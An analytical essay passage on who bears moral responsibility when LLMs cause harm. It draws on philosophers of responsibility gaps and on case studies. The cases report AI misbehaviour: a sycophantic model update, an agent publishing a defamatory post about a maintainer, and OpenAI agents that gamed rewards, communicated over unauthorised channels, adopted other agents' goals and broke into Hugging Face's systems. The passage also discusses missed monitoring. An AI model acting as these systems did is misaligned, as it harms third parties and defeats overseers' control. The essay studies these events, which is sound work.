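Functionalists would object that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its function, whatever the system is made of. Many philosophers also hold that an agent is free enough to be responsible if its actions respond to reasons, even if everything it does has a prior cause. On these views a machine could in principle be a moral agent. It would need to register the reasons against an action, hold back because of them, and recognise afterwards when it had failed. Keshet replies that a system can match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it.

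This reply is too quick, because functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. The introspection experiments described earlier provide some evidence that models can distinguish their own outputs from words that researchers have inserted.

But that is a very small part of what a commitment involves. Keshet points out that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, defend breaking them in another, and treat neither view as binding. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can challenge them about it the next day. An airline's assistant can apologise to one customer for a mistake, and the copy that serves the next customer will have no record of it.

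Today's LLMs therefore fail on both accounts, although future systems might not. An agent that recorded its promises, kept them, and corrected itself when it broke one would come closer to meeting a functionalist's standard, though Keshet could still argue that the record meant nothing to the agent.

Sparrow also rules out the machine because a responsible agent must be a fit target for punishment, and punishment has to make its target suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow would count this as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, also requires a responsible being to be able to feel the effects of other people's reactions, but adds that this is not enough. A dog can feel pain, yet we don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase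 with its tail. Retraining a model that attempted blackmail may improve its behaviour, as new brakes improve a car, but the improvement alone doesn't make the retraining a punishment.

Leibo and colleagues set these questions aside and ask which duties it would be useful to give an AI system. They compare it with a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship that has caused damage, hear a case against it and sell it to pay the claim. The rule exists because owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and nobody thinks the ship is conscious. In the same way, a court could seize the money of an AI agent that is still running after its owner has died. Leibo and colleagues think a person's rights and duties can be assigned separately, so such an agent could face penalties without having a vote.

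This could compensate victims, but it would make the agent no more blameworthy than the ship. It also works only if the agent has assets worth seizing. If an airline registered its booking agent as a separate legal person with 500 dollars in its account, a passenger with a claim for 5,000 dollars would get only 500, and the airline could register another agent the next day. Air Canada's defence would have protected the airline similarly. The proposal makes more sense for the systems that Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind, whose owners are dead or impossible to identify.

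Even if a model could be blameworthy, that would not automatically clear the people around it. Sparrow assumes it would, because he holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. But in Davidson's example, Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and both are to blame.

### An unbroken chain of human choices

If LLMs are not moral agents, the people who deploy them lose an excuse. Sparrow grants that a merely unpredictable machine would be like long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. The officer who orders the fire accepts that risk. Sparrow excuses the officer only when the machine really chooses its own targets. Anyone who agrees with Keshet that an LLM chooses nothing should therefore compare an airline's managers with the officer who orders artillery fire.

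Matthias's excuse depends on machines that keep learning while in use. An LLM's weights usually stay the same until the developer changes them, so the developer can test exactly the model that customers will get. But the input changes, and it can include text from customers, web pages and an agent's own notes that nobody has tested the model on.

Hilbert argues that an unbroken chain of human intent connects the objective to the output. Machine learning can't start until a person specifies an objective, and people also make the later choices, including how to watch for harm after release. Hilbert applies this even to "unsupervised" learning, comparing it to an employee who receives only general objectives but is still following orders. If one model supplies the rewards for training another, the chain gets longer but doesn't break, because a person set up the first model. It would break only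 if a system replaced its objectives with new ones that had no human origin, which no existing system can do.

Hilbert explains the role of chance by comparing an LLM to a die with astronomically many sides. If a manufacturer makes a die with the same number on every face, it knows and intends the result of every throw. If it makes a fair die, it chooses the probabilities but not any particular result. Suppose that throwing five sixes in a row would cause damage. The chance of this in any five throws is 1 in 7,776. The manufacturer can't predict when it will happen, but it can work out how often, and it can warn buyers or design a different die. Similarly, an LLM's developer is still responsible when outputs are random, but for the choice of probabilities rather than the particular output.

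The break-in at Hugging Face fits this account well. OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure what its models could do, and the agent broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to score higher on the test. Investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agent over four and a half days. Although nobody at OpenAI chose the target, people there did choose to run a capable hacking agent without its usual safeguards, and an attack on the wrong computer is an obvious risk of doing so.

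The thesis is weaker as a claim about intent. The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent took every step deliberately, yet the agent did not learn the goal they intended. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends, but nobody chose running past the coin as a means to anything. The unbroken chain from objective to output is a series of deliberate acts, each of which helped to cause the next.

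Such a series also proves too much. Parents choose a child's language, school and upbringing, and their influence never ends, but an adult who robs a bank is still responsible for the robbery. Sparrow compares developers with parents whose children have left home, Hilbert compares them with a parent who lends the car to a 15-year-old for driving lessons, and they reach opposite conclusions. The driving lesson is the better comparison for a developer that runs its own model, because the developer can watch what the model does and withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights for anyone to download can no longer do that.

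The comparison with a die is also limited because anyone can calculate the chance of five sixes, while a developer has to estimate from tests how often its model will do harm, and may not have thought of the right test. Hilbert allows for this by grading people on what they "knew or should have known" about the risks. The chain of choices therefore helps to identify who might be responsible, but it doesn't establish whether each of them should have known about the harm.

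### A thousand harmful replies a day

Matthias did consider statistics. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, he wrote, this does not guarantee that a particular lift will, so he thought such figures were no use for deciding who is responsible. An invented example suggests otherwise. Suppose one reply in a million from an LLM is seriously harmful, perhaps because it tells someone to combine two dangerous medicines, and the model produces a billion replies a day. Then

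expected harmful replies per day = 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000.

Any particular reply is almost certain to be safe, and no one can tell in advance which will be harmful. But if the failures are independent, the daily total will typically differ from 1,000 by only about √1,000, or 32, and on almost every day it will be between 900 and 1,100. The chance of a day with no harmful replies is about *e*<sup>−1,000</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>434</sup>.

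A developer that knows this rate can't claim it had no idea anyone would get hurt. But a small company that uses the same model for 1,000 replies a day should expect only one harmful reply every 1,000 days, so it could run the system for two years without seeing any. It couldn't easily discover the problem by testing either, because it would need about three million test replies without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The developer is much better placed to find out, and the small company has to rely on what the developer tells it.

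Knowing that some people will get hurt does not by itself put anyone at fault. Road planners know that people will die on a new motorway. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept AI on similar terms if the failure rate is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bridges have established standards of care, whereas people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for AI.

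Some cases are clear even without an agreed standard. If a cheap filter would reduce the rate in the example to one in ten million, leaving it out would cause about 900 extra harmful replies a day. Nobody could say which 900 people the filter would have protected, but the developer would still be at fault for not using it.

Real developers have such figures. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. OpenAI can therefore expect that if its model tends to agree with whatever users tell it, it will agree with some who are having delusions.

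### What OpenAI should have known about flattery

On 25 April 2025, before publishing that estimate, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released.

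OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results on the usual tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it.

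OpenAI plainly had control, since it could have delayed the update and withdrew it within days. Its knowledge is less clear. Nobody could have predicted which user the model would praise for a terrible plan, and OpenAI can say that its changes were harmless separately but harmful together. But it could have foreseen this kind of failure, because people tend to reward answers that please them, its own staff had raised the risk, and its testers had noticed something odd. The missing test is no more of an excuse than a missed brake inspection. OpenAI should have known that the update might make the model more sycophantic, even if it could not have known by how much.

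The network's opacity had very little to do with this. OpenAI could have measured flattery by reading the model's answers, without understanding how the network produced them. Any developer that now rewards its model for pleasing users without checking for sycophancy has a weaker excuse than OpenAI had, because it can read the review.

Hilbert uses results from KORA, a child safety benchmark, to argue that such problems are business choices and not unavoidable. On emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent, but the later GPT-5.4 scored only 77 per cent. The improvement shows that developers can do a great deal about the problem. The drop is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have given other goals priority or may have made the model less safe without meaning to, as it did with GPT-4o.

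### Going back to an earlier choice

The arguments about the missing test and the neglected brakes both rely on tracing, the philosophical term for basing blame for a harm on an earlier choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but knew about the risk, could weigh it and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that people can be responsible for events they set in motion but can no longer control, and that Matthias and Sparrow are wrong to require such control.

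This works well for an airline that lets an LLM agent cancel bookings without approval, although it knows that some cancellations will be wrong.

The chapter goes too far when it calls the user the most obvious person to blame, as with the occupant of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist. By this reasoning, an airline passenger who knows that chatbots make mistakes and asks the airline's assistant about refunds would be responsible for its wrong answer. But the driver with epilepsy is to blame largely for putting other people at risk, whereas the passenger risks only their own money and had no say in how the airline set up or tested the assistant.

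Tracing also fails, as the chapter accepts, when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm at the time of the earlier choice. Imagine that in 2024 a company fine-tuned a model on insecure code so that it could help test security software, and the model then advised a customer to rob a bank. The company could have foreseen bad code, but it had no reason to expect criminal advice, since emergent misalignment was not yet public knowledge. This is a real gap, and opacity created it, because nobody understood what such training does inside a network. But the gap was temporary, and a company that does the same thing now without testing the model on other subjects should foresee this kind of harm.

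In other cases the harm results from a choice that was right. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis may suffer terribly and spend money on treatment. The designers had control and knew this could happen, but they did nothing wrong. They chose the less dangerous kind of error, and without the system the clinic might have missed real cancers. Nobody is to blame, though the clinic may still owe the patient an explanation and help with the costs.

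### Other candidates

A company can also make a bad decision that none of its members supports. Da Silva describes a puzzle about a committee that votes separately on each condition for a decision. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release a chatbot, and their rules require a majority on each of three questions.

| | Is it accurate enough? | Does it protect privacy? | Is it safe for children? | Would this manager release it? |
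|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules require release |

If the chatbot then harms a child, the first manager can point to a vote against it, and the other two can say that they would not have released it either. In such cases, the philosopher Philip Pettit would hold the company itself responsible, as an agent distinct from its members. This is reasonable when people want an apology, compensation or a change in the rules. It will not satisfy anyone who wants somebody to suffer, because a company can't feel pain. The managers in this example are still partly to blame, since each could see that the procedure was about to result in the release of a product that all three opposed.

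Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. An airline's chief executive could do the same for its booking agent. Da Silva reports Kiener's dilemma for such proposals. If the executive was at fault, there was no gap to fill. If not, accepting responsibility can't make the executive guilty. This is right about guilt, but the executive can still take on duties to explain, apologise and pay. Promising to do this for every mistake also gives the executive a strong reason to ask for better tests before the launch.

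### Whether somebody should answer

Da Silva argues that a responsibility gap requires both harm without a responsible person and a justified sense that someone ought to be responsible. When a storm destroys a house despite every precaution, to use Da Silva's example, nobody expects to find a culprit, so there is no gap. Himmelreich's test, which Da Silva discusses, is whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible for it. An employee of the airline who cancelled the wrong passenger's seat without checking would be responsible, so the same mistake by an LLM agent is a more plausible case of a gap than storm damage, provided that the agent has some minimal kind of agency.

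Some philosophers deny that AI creates responsibility gaps. Da Silva's definition of a gap builds on work by Köhler and colleagues, who doubt that new technology produces one. Königs calls the gap a "philosophical mirage", arguing that harm from AI comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. This is true of many incidents, but the company that trained a model on insecure code in 2024 was neither reckless nor malicious.

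Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the idea of a responsibility gap on the grounds that moral responsibility is a flexible process, which includes asking people for their reasons as well as blaming them. Even if nobody deserves blame for an assistant's bad advice, a customer can still demand an explanation from the company and expect it to change something. Da Silva replies that an explanation does not always provide redress. A customer who lost 5,000 dollars may understand exactly what went wrong and still want the money back.

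*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that a gap in responsibility might not matter much. We blame people partly to prevent further harm, and an engineer can sometimes repair a system without anyone taking the blame. We also blame people to affirm the victim's dignity, but a funeral can do that too. However, an engineer needs a reason to repair the system, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people have less incentive to prevent harm if they can always avoid blame for it. And after a funeral, the family still wouldn't know why someone died and who decided to take the risk, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

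The philosopher John Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about choices in which every option does serious wrong to somebody. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. Danaher distinguishes three responses: the staff can tell themselves that the choice is not tragic (illusionism), a doctor can decide and live with the guilt (responsibilisation), or the staff can leave the decision to someone or something else (delegation). Delegating to a machine would spare the doctor the guilt, and the machine would feel none. But this works only if we accept that nobody bears full responsibility for the result.

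Danaher has a good point about choices like this one, although someone still has to answer for the rules the machine follows. The argument does not apply to ordinary mistakes, and companies could easily abuse it. For example, an airline that oversells a flight might spare its staff an unpleasant task by asking an LLM agent to decide which passengers to leave behind, even though the choice is necessary only because the airline sold too many tickets.

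Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that these disputes repeat older ones about responsibility, especially about the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about whom we may resent will find more gaps than someone who thinks it is mainly about who has to explain and repair, because there can be nobody we may resent for an incident even when someone still has to explain it and repair the harm.

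### Four gaps and what opacity contributes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps with different causes. One is a gap in culpability, which was the concern of Matthias and Sparrow. The other three involve explaining decisions and preventing harm.

| Gap | What goes wrong | What the model's opacity contributes | What can cause it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone who helped to cause the harm has a good excuse | A lot, if nobody could foresee that kind of harm | Large organisations in which many people each play a part |
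| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions to each other | A lot, if they rely on the model's judgement | Trade secrets, or no occasion to ask |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | Something, if the model made the decision | Private contractors, and officials who no longer decide cases themselves |
| Active responsibility | People do not see their duty to prevent harm, or do not act on it | Very little | Poor training, business culture and pressure from superiors |

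Opacity contributes more to the gap in moral accountability than to the other gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. The doctor may have done nothing wrong, and the diagnosis may be correct. An employee who has to defend an LLM's refusal of a refund is in the same position, and may be tempted to make up a reason. A company can avoid much of this problem by requiring the employee to check the refund policy and decide the case personally.

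Public accountability often fails for reasons unrelated to neural networks. When a government automates decisions about welfare benefits, much of the discretion passes from officials who meet applicants to the people who write the software. Some of these programmers work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite US cases in which contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

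Da Silva objects to grouping these problems together because solving one may not help with the others. A complete account of the circuits behind a harmful reply would help the doctor and the welfare applicant, but it would not make an innocent engineer guilty, and it might show that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The gap in active responsibility arises before any harm has happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that its products benefit the public and that reducing their bad effects is someone else's job. Learning more about the model would not change this manager's belief. At OpenAI, some testers noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong. A company can decide in advance who has the authority to stop a release when testers report something like that, even without knowing what happens inside the model.

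## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Suppose a developer retrains its model to ask fewer questions before acting. An airline engineer who hasn't heard about the change lets the model pay refunds. Because the old model rarely made mistakes, a manager reassigns the employees who used to check its payments. Over one weekend, the airline pays thousands of refunds to the wrong people. Each decision looked sensible to the person who made it, and the developer, the engineer and the manager can each blame the other two.

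In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought individuals could still be held responsible, depending on what each had contributed, known and been able to do. He objected to automatically blaming the person at the top, who may have had no way of knowing, and to blaming only the organisation, which lets individuals escape responsibility.

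### Barriers to holding anyone to account

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people to account when computers do harm.

- **Many hands:** Teams build software, often from parts that other teams wrote. One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its failures had no single author.
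- **Bugs:** Everyone expects software to contain errors, so people treat a harmful error as bad luck and not as somebody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** People blame the machine, as Air Canada tried to, and stop looking for whoever made the mistake.
- **Ownership without liability:** Companies claim the rights to their software and the profits from it, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

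No developer can remove every wrong answer from an LLM, which makes it more tempting to excuse errors as inevitable bugs. But that excuse covers only the errors that remain after reasonable care, so it does not apply to a developer that left out an inexpensive filter.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand.

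If an airline has an employee approve every cancellation its language model proposes, the employee has real control only with enough time to check each booking and the authority to refuse. Someone who has to approve 600 cancellations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. The employee will miss some errors, and the airline will then be able to name the person who approved them.

### Whether responsibility gaps are just many hands

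In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that AI has not created a new kind of responsibility gap. Either the gap is an instance of the problem of many hands, or we should accept that a collective can be responsible instead of looking for an individual. Which applies depends on how we think of AI agency.

One way to test this is to imagine that a single person made all the decisions and knew everything the people involved knew. If that person would be to blame, the only difficulty was that knowledge and control were spread among several people. This is true of the refund example, because anyone who knew that the model had become less cautious and could now pay out money should have kept the checks in place.

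The company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code before emergent misalignment was public knowledge is different, because pooling everything its employees knew would not have revealed the danger. Blaming the company as a collective doesn't help either, since it knew no more than its employees did. So Llorca Albareda's claim is too strong. Some responsibility gaps come from what nobody knows about LLMs, and they would exist even if one person did all the work.

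LLMs also make the older problem worse. The teams behind OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have told each other about every change and still not have known the combined effect, so they needed to test the changes together as well as discuss them.

Llorca Albareda could still be right about most of the harm that LLMs do. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 can help check this, because enough is public to ask who decided what, who knew about the danger, and whether the victims could find those people.

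### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026 an LLM agent called MJ Rathbun, running an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, turned it down because the project requires a human to take part in every contribution and he had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

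The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Nobody claimed to be running the agent, and it kept offering code to other projects.

Shambaugh then collected the public record of the account's activity. The account had been active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours after starting. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that software was acting without a person at the keyboard. But the record could not show what instructions the agent had received.

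The operator came forward in the middle of the month but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

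The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right or let people bully it. The agent ran on OpenClaw software, whose standard version of this file includes text inviting the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have added them. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent attacked him without instructions, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an AI.

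Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. That is right about the danger, but the answer matters more for blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one. Both possibilities still point to the operator, who gave an agent with a quarrelsome personality its own blog, discouraged it from asking before it replied, and did not check what it published. The stricter view of foresight might excuse the operator for not predicting a post about Shambaugh, but on the looser view the operator is responsible because they could expect the agent to insult somebody.

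The operator's conduct over the following days is harder to excuse. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator told it only to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why. They could have taken away its blog or switched it off. The agent was therefore wrong when it argued, in a comment posted during this time, that an operator can do little more than add a note to a prompt, unlike a boss, who can retrain or dismiss a subordinate.

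The companies that supplied the models are harder to judge, because the operator had arranged for each of them to see only part of the agent's activity. Yet the personality file contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and Shambaugh finds it remarkably tame. A model that writes a personal attack after such mild instructions has a fault that its developer should fix. Nobody can identify that developer without knowing which model wrote the post.

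One person had nearly all the relevant control and could have read the blog to learn what they did not already know. Shambaugh could not find that person, which was a bigger obstacle than the number of people involved.

The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. An AI tool had also generated the false text in the attack, but this time readers knew whom to complain to.

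### Three explanations for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and deploys it on the social network X, where users can ask it questions in public. On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI attributed these answers to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early that morning. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the change bypassed xAI's normal review, and the company did not disclose who made it.

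xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a change that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism on an employee who used to work at OpenAI. Someone who edits a prompt without permission has control over the edit and usually knows what it is for, so it may be fair to blame that person. But attention to one employee can distract from the managers who were responsible for the review process, much as Elish describes. By May they had already seen one person get a political change into Grok's prompt. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

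Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some outdated instructions. xAI ran experiments to find which lines had caused the trouble, and named three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

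Musk offered two other explanations that week. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he complained that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. The public was thus given three explanations (provocative users, old instructions and bad training), and each suggests that different people were responsible.

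All three explanations could be partly right. Extremist posts gave Grok a tone to copy, the old instructions told it to copy that tone, and Grok had learned in pretraining what such posts sound like. xAI's experiments are evidence that the instructions made a difference, but they do not show that the instructions would have had the same effect on a model with different training. xAI could have tested that by giving another model the same instructions and posts.

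Whether the fault lay in the prompt or the training matters to an engineer, but it does little to divide the blame between companies, because xAI was responsible for both. Users who deliberately provoked Grok deserve some of the blame for what they got it to write, but they don't fully explain its behavior, since Engadget reports that Grok sometimes referred to the Nazis without being provoked.

xAI is also in a poor position to plead ignorance. It had learned in May what a bad prompt could do, and had promised constant monitoring. In July its staff noticed the problem in the morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours in all, until about 3 p.m. Nobody needs to understand a neural network to stop it posting. xAI's statement gives the time of the update and the wording of the instructions without naming anyone who approved either. Grok's own account later called the episode a "bug-induced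 nightmare", which blames a bug and makes the computer the one to explain it.

### Warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI developed, deployed and used the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since its own staff had set them the test. The many people involved all worked for the company. OpenAI's later accounts describe several occasions when someone there noticed something was wrong.

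| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not know how much the agents were communicating |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using this channel | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
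| 4–5 July | The agents' activity had caused an outage | The security team made repairs, and testing resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and traced the break-in to its own agents |

The worst of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know about it for a week. Hugging Face had worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

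OpenAI has described the missed warnings in two ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes its technical report, which says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day, says that some of them "should have". OpenAI admits in both cases that it had control, but only in the summary that someone had good enough reason to act and did not.

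It is less clear who that someone was. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June were closest to the incident, so they are the most likely to be blamed. They made a bad decision, but OpenAI does not say whether they knew what another team had seen a month earlier. The people who decided how staff should report such observations, and who had the authority to stop a test, may bear more responsibility than whoever was on duty that day. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour had come to light (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). That fairly describes the company as a whole, but it may be unfair to individual employees, because recklessness means ignoring a known risk and each of them may have known only part of it.

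OpenAI named four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident: the models cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Training may have encouraged the cheating. In one case, an agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed. This caution is appropriate because a rise in cheating during training does not by itself show that the cheating caused the break-in.

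The evidence is better for the safeguards that OpenAI had left off. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. OpenAI also found that monitoring the models' chains of thought, which it had not done on this test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. People at OpenAI could therefore have prevented the break-in without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

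This incident supports Llorca Albareda's view. If one person had known everything that OpenAI's staff knew by the end of June and had been able to stop the test, that person would clearly have been at fault for letting it run. No one was so clearly at fault, more because knowledge was scattered across the company than because the network was opaque.

Almost everything the public knows about the warnings comes from OpenAI. The company limited the brief review by METR and Redwood Research to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the observations in May, the alert in June and the decision to resume testing. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on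 30 September. Identifying the responsible company was not enough to hold it to account, because it could still decide which questions to answer.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is an improvement, because in June the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. It also protects on-call staff, who no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they interrupt an expensive experiment.

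### What records can trace

Hugging Face had detailed logs of the intruder's actions but could not tell whose agent it was, because the logs covered only its own computers. Connecting the break-in to OpenAI also required OpenAI's records, which nobody there checked until the alert on 19 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese model that it could run without such restrictions.

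Sometimes investigators can use a log to trace activity to its source. In 2026 OpenAI's agents also spent about two months posting messages to each other on a neglected German programming wiki. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the posts stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to the company visited the wiki. The names alone would have been weak evidence, since anyone can choose such a name. The timing made the connection much more convincing, and OpenAI later confirmed it.

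An agent identifier could make this detective work unnecessary. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people recognise AI agents and trace them to their owners, and would oblige websites to enforce this. Such a system might work as follows:

1. The operator proves their identity to a registry and receives an identifier for the agent.
2. The agent presents the identifier when it opens an account or publishes something.
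3. The website checks it with the registry and keeps it with the record of what the agent did.
4. If someone makes a serious complaint, the registry tells a court or regulator who the operator is.

A registry would not need to make the operator's name public. Shambaugh similarly allowed for anonymity when he was looking for MJ Rathbun's owner. He asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove that they controlled one of its accounts by sending him a unique key and then posting it from that account. With a registry, he could have complained to someone on the first day.

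Identifiers would be much less useful against people who want to hide. Someone running an open model on a home computer can leave the identifier out, and an agent that takes over another person's account would appear under that person's name. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to recognise them as agents. Identifiers would help most with careless operators, who don't plan to do harm and would register if a website required it. In the account Shambaugh considers most likely, MJ Rathbun's operator was careless in this way, although someone who switches providers to limit what each one knew might have refused to register.

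If xAI publishes every version of Grok's system prompt with a date, outsiders can see what the company changed by comparing the instructions before and after Grok's behaviour changes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists xAI's published prompts for several versions of Grok, but found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba for their leading models. The comparison is reliable only if the company keeps the record up to date. In July 2025 Willison noticed that xAI's published prompt history was missing the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour. xAI was updating the history by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

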